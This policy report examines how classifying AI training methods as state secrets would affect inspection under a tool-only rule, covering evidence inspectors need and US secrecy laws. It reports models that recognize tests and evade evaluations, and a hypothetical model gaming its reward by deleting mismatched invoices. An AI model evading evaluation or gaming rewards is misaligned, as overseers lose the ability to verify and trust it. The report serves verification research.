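# Classifying AI Training Methods as State Secrets and What It Does to Inspection

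## What does an inspector of AI training need to see, and what does classification change?

Inspection of AI training means checking how a developer built a model as well as what the finished model can do. The inspector may be an official, a contracted auditor or a foreign or treaty body, but must be outside the developer's chain of command. Inspection matters to policy because some proposed rules would let developers build AI tools but not agents. Under a tool-only rule, a developer may build narrow or non-autonomous systems, such as a translator or a program that reads X-rays, but not an autonomous general agent. Such an agent can be given a goal and work through the many steps towards it, across many kinds of work, with little supervision. Governments also have reasons to keep training methods from rivals, and an inspector may not be allowed to read a method once a state makes it a secret.

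### The stages of training

A frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, begins as a huge set of numbers, called weights, that hold nothing useful. In pretraining, the developer has the model predict each next fragment of an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights after every error. This can occupy thousands of specialized chips for months. The pretrained model can continue almost any text but follows instructions poorly, so the developer fine-tunes it on a smaller set of worked examples.

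Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. When the tasks are long and the model acts through tools such as a browser or a command line, developers call it agentic reinforcement learning. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) describes a simple version of this process. The team gave GLM 4.6, a model with 357 billion parameters (weights), 1,000 training tasks in a simulated enterprise. The model made 16 attempts at each prompt, and each attempt's score was the share of an expert-written checklist that it satisfied. The team hypothesized that this practice teaches agentic skills that carry over to tasks the model has never seen, which is the kind of transfer a tool-only rule is meant to prevent.

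A model's training recipe is the full set of choices behind it: data, algorithms, tasks, reward rules, settings and the order of steps. For example, a hypothetical developer, Larch, registers a model with a regulator as a tool that answers accounting questions. In the last stage of training, Larch puts the model in a simulated office with email, a ledger and a command line, and has it close a company's monthly books on its own.

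### Why testing the finished model falls short

Larch's weights don't record that last stage in a form an inspector can read. More generally, *Puro-2B* (2026) makes the point that an outside group cannot reconstruct a published model's training run from its weights without the data and the recipe.

The inspector can still test the model, and a test can prove a violation, for example if the accounting tool runs a small business unaided for a week. A failure to do so proves much less. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that nobody can yet put an upper bound on what a model is capable of, and that evaluation methods do not hold up well against models that can tell when they are being tested. He treats test results only as grounds for further investigation. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) warns developers against taking a model's stated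 refusals, or its answers in an interview, as evidence of how it will behave as an agent. The gap between what models say and what they do varies, however. In that paper's experiment, two of Anthropic's Claude models openly reported the conflict built into their tasks in 238 of 240 episodes, and the paper attributes the difference between models to particular training choices.

A dishonest developer has simpler ways to beat a test. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that checks on a public product miss any version the developer runs privately. Larch, for example, could sell its model with the email and command-line tools switched off and keep the full version in-house. The paper also notes that a developer might recognize the tester from the prompts or internet address and fake the result.

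Inspecting the training would also miss capabilities added afterward. The RAND study *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) counts "scaffolding and harnesses", software that developers wrap around a trained model, among the techniques that raise capability without retraining. A developer could therefore add a good deal of agency after the inspection. A serious tool-only rule would need checks on both the training and the deployed system.

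### What the inspector would ask for

Scher lists 28 ways to verify limits on AI research, including reviewing training code, training data and experiment logs, and placing full-time auditors inside the companies. For a tool-only rule, the useful evidence consists of six items.

The declared recipe comes first because the inspector checks everything else against it. If Larch's declaration leaves out the simulated office, the omission is itself a breach that the other records can expose. The recipe is also the document a rival would most want. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine a laboratory whose recipe reaches a given capability with substantially less computing than competitors need, and they value the savings at hundreds of millions of dollars. Some of the know-how in a recipe, such as a prompt format or a tuning trick, may take only a few sentences to explain, so an inspector could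 memorize it.

An inspector can learn a great deal about a developer's aims from its task environments, the simulated settings in which a model practices. *Avalon-M1* (2026) lists 147 of them, holding 2,201,439 tasks, with a focus on long tasks. The team built most of the environments itself, many for quantitative finance, scientific research, machine learning and rebuilding software projects. A translation model would not need that kind of practice, so an inspector with the list alone would have strong grounds to call the run agentic. A competitor could use the same list to decide which skills are worth training. Scher includes high-quality reinforcement-learning environments among the things states might try to keep from spreading, and Lawfare notes that the White House's AI Action Plan calls high-quality training data "a national strategic asset". Not all developers think such material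 needs hiding, since the Avalon team plans to publish its in-house environments.

Reward code is the program that scores each attempt. Its scoring rule can be very short. In *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), an episode earns 1 if an automatic verifier accepts the result and 0 otherwise. Such a rule shows an inspector what the developer was rewarding the model for, which is one of the main things a compliance check must establish. Preventing cheating usually takes more work than writing the rule. *StoreBench* (2026), which simulates an online shop, audited 756 trials for loopholes, closed each one it found and added a test to keep it closed. Afterwards, a program that replayed every known exploit averaged 0.04, while honest trading strategies scored between 0.46 and 0.76. Anyone who copies the finished code gets these protections without having to repeat the work.

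Disclosing tool permissions is less risky because a rival learns little from them. They list the operations open to the model during training, and a short list is good evidence of a narrow system. In *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026), the model could use only a declared set of operations for browsing a catalog, probing, committing to an answer and managing a clock, plus a calculation utility with no access to the environment's internals. Larch's list would include email and a command line, which is hard to reconcile with a tool that answers questions.

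An inspector who doubts the paperwork can read training episodes, the step-by-step records of what the model did. There are too many to read in full, since even the small run in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* produced 34,816 scored attempts in 34 training steps. Sampling works well if the inspector draws from the complete set. If 1 percent of episodes are agentic, a random 300 will include at least one about 95 times in 100 (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). Good record-keeping also makes forgery harder. Anyone with access to StoreBench's logs can replay a sequence of actions and get the same ledger, byte for byte. But episodes can also be used as training data. The Openhagen team warmed up its model on turns from the model's own earlier episodes, and a competitor with Larch's transcripts could train on them in the same way.

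Compute logs record which chips ran which jobs and when. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how an inspector would use them. The data center keeps a registry of its work, a verifier re-runs part of that work in a facility both sides trust, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained to hide a forbidden run. A rival would learn the scale of the project and how the developer divides its chips among the stages, but not how the method works. Small training runs are harder to catch this way. For example, the Openhagen team raised the average reward of a model with about 9 billion parameters from 0.20 to 0.61 in 16 updates. Baker and colleagues confine their proposals to work that uses thousands of high-end chips for months, partly because sampling and estimation cannot easily distinguish a small violation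 from statistical noise.

Permissions and compute logs are easy to show but leave the most room for doubt. The environments and the reward code come closest to resolving that doubt, and they are also what a developer or a government would most want to hide.

### One reward file under three kinds of secrecy

Larch's reward file is about forty lines long. It scores each attempt at the monthly books by the share of ten criteria met, allows the model up to 400 actions, and gives zero to any attempt in which the model stops to ask a person for help. Six more lines block a trick Larch found the model using, which was to balance the books by deleting invoices that did not match. The inspector cares about the rule on asking for help because it trains the model to work alone, while a competitor would want the six lines. The regulator has contracted two people to inspect the file, a Brazilian engineer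 who lives in Boston on a work visa and a colleague who is a US citizen.

At the start the file is a trade secret, which is information that a company keeps confidential because it has commercial value, and Larch decides who sees it. Larch shows both inspectors the whole file after they sign a confidentiality agreement. They can tell the regulator what the scoring rule does and why it breaks the law, but the agreement forbids them to pass on the six lines. If they do, Larch can sue. Larch could also refuse to show the file, but a legislature can give the regulator the power to demand it.

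Now suppose the government places reward code under export control. Whether someone can see it without a license then depends partly on nationality. *Deemed exports*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, explains that sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export. *Deemed Export*, guidance from SLAC, a Stanford laboratory, includes reading specifications and talking about them. Under BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, US citizens, permanent residents and protected persons such as refugees fall outside the rule, but the Brazilian engineer does not. If the control covers Brazil, Larch needs a license before she opens the file, although Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports* notes that foreign status alone does not trigger the requirement and that the technology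 matters too.

Her American colleague can keep reading the code, but he cannot explain the six lines to her. They can probably still publish their joint finding that Larch broke the rule, provided it describes none of the controlled code. According to Berkeley Lab's *Above EAR99*, the regulation covers source code but not object code, the compiled form that a machine runs. If so, the engineer might be able to run the compiled scorer on test episodes and watch the result drop to zero whenever the model asks for help. The US government has already used export control to restrict who can access an AI system. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes a directive of June 12, 2026 that required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, though it concerned use of the models and not the methods behind them.

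Classification goes further, because the state both decides who looks and punishes disclosure. The main US text is *Executive Order 13526*, which President Obama signed in 2009. It covers information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it, so a private company's file does not become classified merely because it is sensitive, though some statutes reach further. Suppose Larch finishes the run under a defense contract and the agency marks the reward file Secret, the level between Confidential and Top Secret. Officials choose the level by the damage they expect from disclosure.

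An inspector must now meet three conditions to see the file. An agency must find the inspector eligible, which is what people mean by a security clearance, and the inspector must sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know. The order defines need to know as a determination "within the executive branch" that someone requires specific information for an authorized government function. Agencies must also establish that need before they start the clearance process, so a regulator would find it hard to keep cleared inspectors ready for secrets that nobody has yet told it about.

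A compartment further divides secret information by subject and has its own list of people allowed to see it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a fictional company whose training team works under the codeword ALPINE and whose data team works under SUMMIT. A data researcher who needs to know how the training recipe behaves gets a sanitized summary from an ALPINE colleague. At the strictest level of protection, she does not even know who works in ALPINE. The government's version is the special access program, which Executive Order 13526 allows for exceptionally threatened information. An agency head may allow only two people from the office that oversees government secrecy to have access to such a program, or, for the most sensitive programs, only the office's director.

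Classification almost certainly shuts out the Brazilian engineer. US officials can share classified material with a foreign government or an international body, for instance with the originating agency's consent, but that is a diplomatic decision that Larch cannot make for her. Her colleague may get access if the executive branch agrees that he needs it, which is awkward when the executive branch is also Larch's customer. He reads the same forty lines, but anyone who paraphrases or restates classified material in a new document has to carry its markings over, so his sentence "the model scores zero if it asks a person for help" is probably Secret too. The public might see a bare verdict of pass or fail if the agency decides that the verdict reveals nothing, but nobody outside could check the reasoning. If the colleague discloses the classified material, he faces sanctions that include losing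 his access, and possibly criminal penalties.

The order does forbid officials from classifying information to conceal a violation of law, and it lets authorized holders challenge a marking they think improper. These protections help someone who already holds the file but do little for a regulator who has never seen it.

All three versions of the story also assume that the inspectors know Larch's run exists. Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem in verifying limits on AI research, and a state that classifies a training program can classify its location as well. Once training methods become state secrets, how much of a tool-only rule anyone can enforce therefore depends on who may inspect, what they may say afterward, and which sites no inspector ever enters.

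## Why do some people want training methods kept as state secrets?

People who want training methods kept secret usually have at least one of three reasons, and many have more than one. They want the United States to keep its lead over China, they want to stop spies from stealing from American laboratories, or they fear that some techniques would let small groups build dangerous systems. Each reason requires hiding different things from different people, so each would affect inspection differently.

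### Keeping a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known early case for secrecy in 2024 in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argues that a laboratory needs to protect both its model weights and its "algorithmic secrets", and that the secrets need protection years before the weights do. He thinks stealing the weights of a 2024 model would have helped a rival little, but that researchers were already working out the methods that far more powerful systems would use.

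He estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold a year. Keeping several years of that progress secret would, in his view, give American laboratories an advantage equivalent to 10 to 100 times as much computing power. He thinks US export controls on Nvidia chips have perhaps tripled Chinese laboratories' computing costs, and he complains that the United States is leaking algorithmic advances worth at least as much. He also values the lead for safety, because one or two years would leave time to make very powerful systems safe, while one or two months would mean a breakneck race.

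Aschenbrenner takes nuclear physics as his model for AI secrecy. When the physicist Leo Szilard and colleagues wanted to withhold fission results from Nazi Germany, Niels Bohr insisted that secrecy must never enter physics, and most American physicists also resisted until the military stakes became clear. Aschenbrenner thinks AI secrets can be kept because perhaps only dozens of people need the key details of any one breakthrough. He points to trading firms that keep their edge even though their staff could give it away in an hour's conversation. But he believes only a government can protect AI secrets against an all-out effort by a foreign state. This would require cleared staff, data centers cut off from outside networks, and researchers working in the sealed rooms that agencies use for classified material.

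Some people want to keep training methods secret from foreign governments. In principle, a domestic inspector with a clearance could still examine those methods, but a treaty body with Chinese members hardly could.

### Stopping theft

Other advocates point to security failures that have already happened. Helen Toner, interim head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and a former OpenAI board member, described several in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 a US court found Linwei Ding guilty of taking confidential material from Google, much of it about the company's AI chips, in the first AI-related conviction for economic espionage. In April 2026 hackers seized four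 terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training datasets to leading American AI companies. Only the OpenAI breach was directly a theft of training methods, though a large training set can reveal a lot about how a model is trained.

In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold proposes a new classification system that would treat high-risk AI models and the methods of building them as state secrets, with federal vetting and clearances for staff. Arnold, a political scientist who has written books on the harms of government secrecy, compares AI laboratories to private nuclear facilities and bioweapons laboratories. He cites an attack that reconstructed the design of a small AI model using only the power consumption of the hardware running it. Under his plan, developers of intermediate models would face mandatory transparency and safety evaluations,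 while the state enforced secrecy around weights, new algorithms and model designs. Low-risk models would stay unregulated.

Most writers who want the government to help protect training methods ask for less than classification. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, published on the law and policy site Just Security on November 30, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that Washington must treat the security of frontier laboratories as its own responsibility and stop leaving it to private business decisions. Dagher had already argued in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (2026) that American firms were selling training data to Chinese laboratories and that officials could stop the sales under existing law. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, wants the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies to help companies audit their software. CSET's *Beyond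 Corporate Promises* reports that the companies themselves have called on President Trump to confront industrial espionage. None of these requests requires the government to classify anything, because an agency can help a company guard a training method that remains the company's trade secret.

The theft argument gained an example on October 9, 2026, when the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding an audio recorder behind the television in an executive conference room that he was not authorized to enter. According to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*, OpenAI staff found the device on September 30, and security footage allegedly shows him checking behind the television on October 5. He faces one charge, intercepting or attempting to intercept oral communications, which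 carries up to five years in prison.

These are allegations, and the complaint does not allege spying. The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* reports that prosecutors called the matter a national-security concern in a court filing but left open whether the engineer wanted to enrich himself, help a foreign government, or both. On October 19, a judge ordered him held and set the next hearing for November 6. At that point, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, prosecutors had not yet taken the case to a grand jury and he had not said whether he was guilty. OpenAI reported no sign of improper access to weights or source code.

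The Justice Department linked the prosecution to a presidential memorandum on protecting American advances in superintelligence. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, told CNBC that the case showed "the lengths that people will go to try and supplant our leadership". Asianet Newsable noted that he did not call it state-sponsored.

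Even if prosecutors prove every allegation, the case is a stronger argument for better security than for classification. The company's own staff found the recorder, and prosecutors used an ordinary eavesdropping law. Export controls would not have kept the engineer away from a training recipe, because he had held a green card since 2020 and the rules treat permanent residents like citizens. A clearance system might have excluded him, but he allegedly got into a room that was already off limits to him.

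### Keeping dangerous know-how from spreading

A third worry is that people in any country could misuse a technique. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite researchers who fear that some insights could let non-experts develop dangerous capabilities. They single out methods applied after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, and the scaffolding around a finished model. These methods cost little, so a small team that could never afford to train a frontier model could download a public model and use them to make it more capable.

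Someone who mainly wants to preserve a national lead would guard different things from someone who mainly worries about terrorists. A technique that makes pretraining cheaper is very valuable to a rival with a huge data center but almost useless to a terrorist group. A good set of agentic training tasks might be useful to both.

Supporters of a tool-only rule who think autonomous agents are dangerous enough to ban have a reason to stop people from learning how to build them. But the task environments and reward code that would teach people how are also what an inspector needs to read. This reason for secrecy would also apply within the country, because a public inspection report that explained exactly how a company had broken the rule could teach others to do it.

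It is unclear how many insights should be kept secret. Techniques that improve medical reasoning carry very different risks from techniques that help people make weapons of mass destruction, and many insights make AI better in general. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that whether to spread or restrict these general improvements is highly contested, and they take no position.

### What it would take to guard a method

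Their RAND study is the most detailed account of what protecting training methods would involve. It extends an earlier RAND framework for protecting weights. The team reviewed the literature, consulted 20 experts, and interviewed eight experts at greater length. Ten of the 20 attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten took part remotely. The experts rated how feasible each kind of attack would be for attackers of different strengths and how well various defenses would work. The team compared the two sets of ratings to find where the defenses were too weak or too strong. Most participants were security specialists and only one had expertise in AI research, so the panel was better placed to judge threats than to judge how the defenses would affect research.

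The study identifies 44 ways to steal an insight. Thirty-eight come from the earlier work on weights and range from stolen passwords to a military takeover. The six new ones include getting people to talk, exploiting former employees, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts worried most about human intelligence, meaning recruited insiders and staff who say too much. They thought even an amateur could exploit exposed credentials, badly configured systems or a former employee.

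Insights are harder to guard than weights because they exist in more places. Weights are a file, several terabytes long for a leading model by Toner's estimate, which a developer can keep on a few well-defended servers. An insight can exist as code, as internal documents and as knowledge in its inventors' heads, each of which needs its own protection. Even one of the field's most valuable ideas, the attention mechanism behind modern language models, is simple enough to leak in an overheard phone call.

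A thief can run stolen model weights immediately. Using a stolen training method takes chips, data and skilled engineers, but the thief can apply it to successive generations of models.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five security levels, each matched to a stronger attacker. Every level includes the measures below it.

| Level | Attacker | Examples of what it adds | How the developer divides up its secrets |
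|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One amateur, several days, up to $1,000 | Monitoring of key computers | No formal division |
| 2 | One professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Role-based access, exit procedures, whistleblower protection | Teams share sensitive work only with those who need it |
| 3 | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million, or an insider | Screening of new hires, behavior monitoring, no personal devices for research | Formal compartments with codewords and access lists |
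| 4 | 100 specialists, one year, up to $10 million, with a state's backing | Shielded rooms, offline networks, travel rules | Encryption separates the compartments, and the operating system blocks access between them |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Cleared staff, no remote work, isolated facilities | Nobody works in more than one top compartment |

Levels 1 and 2 are mostly good practice that many companies may already follow. At level 3 staff begin to notice the constraints, though defense contractors already work under similar ones. Level 4 would change daily life, because employees would have to report relationships, clear their publications, follow strict foreign travel rules and be screened when they leave work. The company would also shield rooms against radio signals and sound and plant false information to catch leakers. At level 5 researchers could discuss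 the most protected insights only at approved sites, some might live there, and the security rules would hold even when a critical system was down. Building and accrediting such sites can take years and may require government help. Even then, the study says only that level 5 "could plausibly be claimed" to defeat most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

The team calls its framework "descriptive rather than prescriptive". It sets out what a company would need to protect a given insight from a given attacker, and leaves the company to decide whether the insight is worth that effort. An advocate who cites the study as recommending level 5, or classification, is misreading it.

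### How long would a secret last?

Keeping a method secret helps only while rivals lack it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that an insight's "shelf life" depends on when better methods will replace it and when someone else will discover it. They say some insights give an advantage for weeks and others for years.

The general pace of progress gives a rough idea of how long a lead a training secret could provide. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing that language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. If a rival working alone kept up that pace, a secret that halved the computing needed for training would give a lead of about eight months, and one that cut it tenfold would give a little over two years. A hundredfold cut, Aschenbrenner's upper figure, would give more than four years. These are averages, and a rival might get lucky or miss a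 key idea entirely.

Analysts can estimate how far China trails the United States in AI more easily than they can explain why. *After Mythos*, a 2026 playbook from the think tank IAPS, puts China's AI ecosystem seven to eight months behind the American frontier, and The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* cites seven to ten months. Such a small gap might mean that Chinese laboratories are stealing American methods or that they don't need to. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whom Aschenbrenner quotes, assumed in 2024 that China was getting "nightly downloads" of all American AI research. If he was right, most of the remaining gap must come from something other than secret methods, such as China's limited supply of advanced chips, and classifying the methods would protect only future discoveries.

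Toner sees strong evidence that Chinese companies use distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic attributed more than 16 million such exchanges, through over 24,000 accounts, to three Chinese firms. But Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason those firms keep up. She told the senators that Chinese AI scientists are "genuinely innovative" and that a policy that assumed otherwise would be mistaken. She also noted that researchers often take insights with them when they change employers. Classifying training recipes would do little about distillation, which works through products that American companies sell to the public.

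The case for state secrecy depends most on how often a Chinese laboratory independently finds something an American one is hiding, but Toner gives no figure for this. If rivals usually find the same thing within months, classification would burden American researchers and shut out inspectors while gaining very little time. The example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, shows how hard the question is to settle. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that its models matched leading American ones on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the computing, thanks partly to better algorithms. They use this to show why a rival would want to steal insights, but it also shows that a rival can produce its own.

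Outsiders can also work out some insights once a product is on sale. They easily noticed and copied the idea of a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, but a subtle training trick may leave no trace in the product. State secrecy is therefore most useful for methods that outsiders cannot detect, which are also the hardest for an inspector to find by testing the finished model.

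### What secrecy costs research

Aschenbrenner accepts that strict security would slow American laboratories, but argues that a country keeping 90 percent of its speed and all its secrets is better off than one that runs at full speed while rivals instantly steal everything. That comparison assumes the worst about leaks. A fairer test is whether secrecy delays rivals by more than it delays the laboratories themselves. With his illustrative slowdown of 10 percent, two years of secrecy would set American laboratories back about two and a half months, so it would have to set China back by more than that to be worthwhile.

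The slowdown could well be larger at the highest security levels. AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, which strict compartments prevent, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the ban on working across top compartments particularly challenging. Their experts disagreed sharply about whether the protection was worth the drawbacks, though those who stressed security generally admitted that the drawbacks were large, and those who stressed the drawbacks did not deny the threat. An earlier RAND report on frontier AI security warned that overly strict requirements could limit innovation, keep small firms out and hurt American competitiveness.

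Secrecy could also lead laboratories to lose staff. Toner wants companies to be able to vet and monitor staff who hold sensitive secrets, but she warns against broad measures that would drive out foreign researchers, on whom American AI depends heavily. Aschenbrenner replies that competing firms won't accept the friction of tighter security alone, and that a sudden crackdown later would hurt more than gradual tightening now. This is a good argument for common security standards, but a much weaker one for including classification in them.

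Some critics worry more about power. In *Locked Down*, Anton Leicht argues that governments tend to absorb strategic technologies, and he expects them to do the same with AI: "information is controlled, power is consolidated". He accepts that the security risks are real and thinks some kind of lockdown is coming anyway. But he wants security measures that spread power as well as concentrate it, because otherwise frontier AI could end up controlled by intelligence agencies or capricious political appointees.

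### Where outside inspectors fit in

Arnold mentions one outside check for his most secret tier, government-audited data centers. He lists it among the technical safeguards, so the auditors would presumably examine physical and network security, not what a company was training its models to do. A more serious problem is that he would sort models partly by their capacity for autonomous decisions and strategic planning, the abilities that a tool-only rule forbids. The more clearly Larch, the fictional developer from the previous section, was breaking that rule, the more likely its methods would be to become state secrets.

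The RAND study concentrates on what a company can do internally, and some of its measures would help an inspector while others would get in the way. Level 4 includes write-once storage for critical records and tracking of who opened which data, which would make it harder for a company to alter the record of what it did. It also includes self-deleting copies and deliberate misinformation, which could leave an inspector with missing or false documents. Compartments would hinder inspection most, because an inspector has to put the tasks, the reward rules and the order of steps together to judge whether a training run produced an agent, and at level 5 the company tries to make sure that almost nobody can. An inspector who saw all of this information would also be an obvious target for spies.

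Toner comes closest to explaining how inspection could survive. She told the senators that companies must not use intellectual property as an excuse for withholding information about risks, and she suggested that independent auditors could work in a company's offices under a nondisclosure agreement. She added that a company's secrets are already exposed to spies on its own computers, so the question is how much risk an extra reader adds. She thinks most of what the public and the government need, such as test results, safety analyses and the goals a developer trains its models to pursue, overlaps little with trade secrets.

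Under a tool-only rule, there is more overlap between what inspectors need to see and what is sensitive. A statement of goals would help, but a dishonest developer can write a misleading one, so the inspector would have to check it against training recipes and datasets, which Toner considers sensitive. If the government had classified those records, the auditors she describes would need more than a nondisclosure agreement with the company.

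In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the United States to extend its lead over China while also developing technology to verify agreements between parties that do not trust each other. They see the lead as leverage in negotiations. Under their approach, a government can protect its methods and still prepare for inspection, but it has to develop the verification technology before it needs it.

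## Which laws could make a training method secret?

US officials could use four legal powers to keep outsiders from reading a training recipe: the president's classification order, the Atomic Energy Act, the Invention Secrecy Act and the Export Control Reform Act. Some fit a private company's methods much better than others. Suppose Larch, the fictional developer, has invented a reinforcement-learning technique and published nothing about it. Its software checks the model's work at intervals during a long task and rewards partial progress, which teaches the model to work alone for hundreds of steps at a tenth of the usual cost. A rival would want this technique, and an inspector enforcing a tool-only rule would need to understand it.

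### The classification order

Presidents have run the general classification system by executive order since the 1940s. Executive Order 13526 is the version that Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, treat as current, though a president can replace it by signing another. (Aaron Scher also wrote the list of ways to verify research limits.)

The order sets four conditions for classifying information for the first time. The government must own or control the information, produce it, or have others produce it. The information must belong to one of eight subjects, which include scientific and technological matters relating to national security. An official with the authority to classify must make the decision. That official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably cause.

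Larch's technique would probably meet the conditions on subject and damage. It fails the ownership condition because Larch invented it with its own staff and money. The government would also have difficulty claiming control, which the order defines as the originating agency's power to regulate access to the information. An agency probably can't acquire that power just by regulating AI companies or asking one of them for a copy.

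A contract can give the government the authority to classify the technique. If the Defense Department pays Larch to develop it, Larch produces it for the government, and the contract can specify which results Larch must treat as classified. If a contractor unexpectedly produces information that looks classifiable, it must protect the information and send it to the agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. Work that Larch did before the contract is harder to classify. Larch could fairly claim that the technique remains its own, while the agency could classify the fact that a particular military system depends on it.

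Companies have some reason to welcome such a contract. They already hide their best methods from competitors, and the contract gives a company that doesn't want to show its training runs to a regulator another reason to refuse. So the ownership condition protects an unwilling company from the state, but it doesn't help an inspector when the company and the state both want secrecy.

An agency might also be able to classify an inspection report even when it cannot classify the method. Government inspectors write their findings for the government, so the findings meet the ownership condition even if Larch's technique is still an ordinary trade secret.

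### Nuclear data and "born secret"

The Atomic Energy Act can make information secret whether or not the government owns it. Congress passed the Act in 1946 and rewrote it in 1954. It puts the most sensitive nuclear information in its own category, Restricted Data. This covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and on the use of that material to produce energy, except for what officials have since released. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that such information is classified from the moment anyone creates it, whether the creator is a government laboratory, a company or a student. Lawyers call it “born secret” because no official has to decide to classify it.

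The Department of Energy decides what information leaves the Restricted Data category. Mark and Scher note that it can release information for several practical purposes, including civilian nuclear power and the verification of arms-control treaties. The 1954 text also ties secrecy to inspection by barring the exchange of Restricted Data with other countries, with some exceptions, until effective and enforceable international safeguards exist. Nuclear secrecy law has therefore allowed for inspection for decades, much more directly than the classification order does.

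The Act does not cover Larch's technique, however powerful it is, because the technique has nothing to do with atomic weapons. But if Larch applied it in a simulated weapons laboratory, the tasks, reward code and transcripts could all contain Restricted Data, even if Larch had no government contract and its engineers had worked everything out from textbooks.

Zhang and Henderson extend the argument to the finished model. They suggest that if members of the public could extract weapons information from published weights, then the weights, or the part of them that holds the information, may be born secret. If the model is closed and its developer can filter the answers, perhaps only the answers would be born secret. They also say that the Energy Secretary or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a developer, and that the Attorney General could ask a court to block a release. The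 criminal provisions require an intent to injure the United States or reason to believe that the data will be used to injure it, but Zhang and Henderson think a developer's own public warnings about nuclear risks might help prosecutors prove this.

No court has ruled on whether these ideas apply to an AI system. If Zhang and Henderson are right, inspection becomes legally sensitive, because an outside evaluator who tests whether a model can design a warhead is trying to obtain Restricted Data. They want the government to publish clear thresholds and a procedure for evaluating models, partly because small developers lack the private contacts in Washington that the largest laboratories have.

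### Secrecy orders on patents

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can bar an inventor from disclosing an invention it neither funded nor owns. Mark and Scher mention an earlier version, a 1917 statute that let the Commissioner of Patents keep certain privately developed inventions secret.

When someone applies for a patent, patent officials show the application to the defense agencies if they think publishing it might harm national security. If an agency concludes that publication would do harm, the commissioner orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. An order lasts for up to a year, and the agencies can have it renewed indefinitely. An inventor who discloses the invention without permission can lose the right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years. An inventor can claim compensation for damage caused by an order.

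Officials have used this power on academic computer science. In 1978 George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, received a secrecy order on a cipher device he had applied to patent. Officials withdrew the order within months, after he and his university protested.

The Act can apply to Larch's technique only if Larch applies for a patent. Larch has good reason not to, because a patent grants exclusive rights in return for publishing how the invention works. Larch could instead protect the technique for years by keeping it secret, as long as nobody leaks it or discovers it independently. The Act therefore suits private inventions in principle but will rarely apply to the most valuable training methods. If the technique were under a secrecy order, Larch would generally need permission before showing it to an inspector.

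### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the existing law most likely to cover a private company's technique. It applies to dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, regardless of who owns them. According to *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025), a law-journal note, the Commerce Department's export office, BIS, enforces the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. The State Department runs a separate, stricter system for weapons and other items specially designed for military use.

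The regulations cover "technology", which includes the know-how needed to develop, produce or use an item. BIS can restrict a technology by adding it to the Commerce Control List, a numbered list of controlled items. It can also use what Cremean calls catch-all controls, which depend on the recipient or the intended use and apply even to unlisted items. And it can tell a single company by letter that a particular transfer needs a license. Such a letter takes effect without a public rulemaking, and Anthropic's experience in June 2026 showed how quickly one can change who may use a system.

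Cremean found that the list-based controls on AI dealt mostly with hardware and that the few on software were narrow. Apart from the 2025 rule on model weights, she describes no control that would specifically cover a general training technique. Larch's technique would therefore probably fall under EAR99, the residual category for items that the regulations cover but the list does not name. Exporters can send most EAR99 items to most countries without a license.

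BIS could change that, but the Act allows controls only after full consideration of their effect on the US economy. For emerging technologies, BIS must also consider whether foreign countries are developing the same technology, how a control would affect American development, and whether it would limit the technology's spread abroad. If Chinese laboratories were likely to find Larch's technique within months, a control would look weak on foreign development and on limiting spread. Cremean herself argues that many controls on AI software would be ineffective.

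A company that disagreed with BIS would have trouble winning in court. When Cremean wrote, only FedEx had challenged the Act's application. It objected to fines for shipping packages that contained restricted goods, arguing that the rules forced it to police the contents of an almost unlimited number of parcels. The trial and appeals courts both ruled for the government because the rules were rationally connected to a legitimate interest. Cremean concludes that courts will generally uphold export decisions that serve national security.

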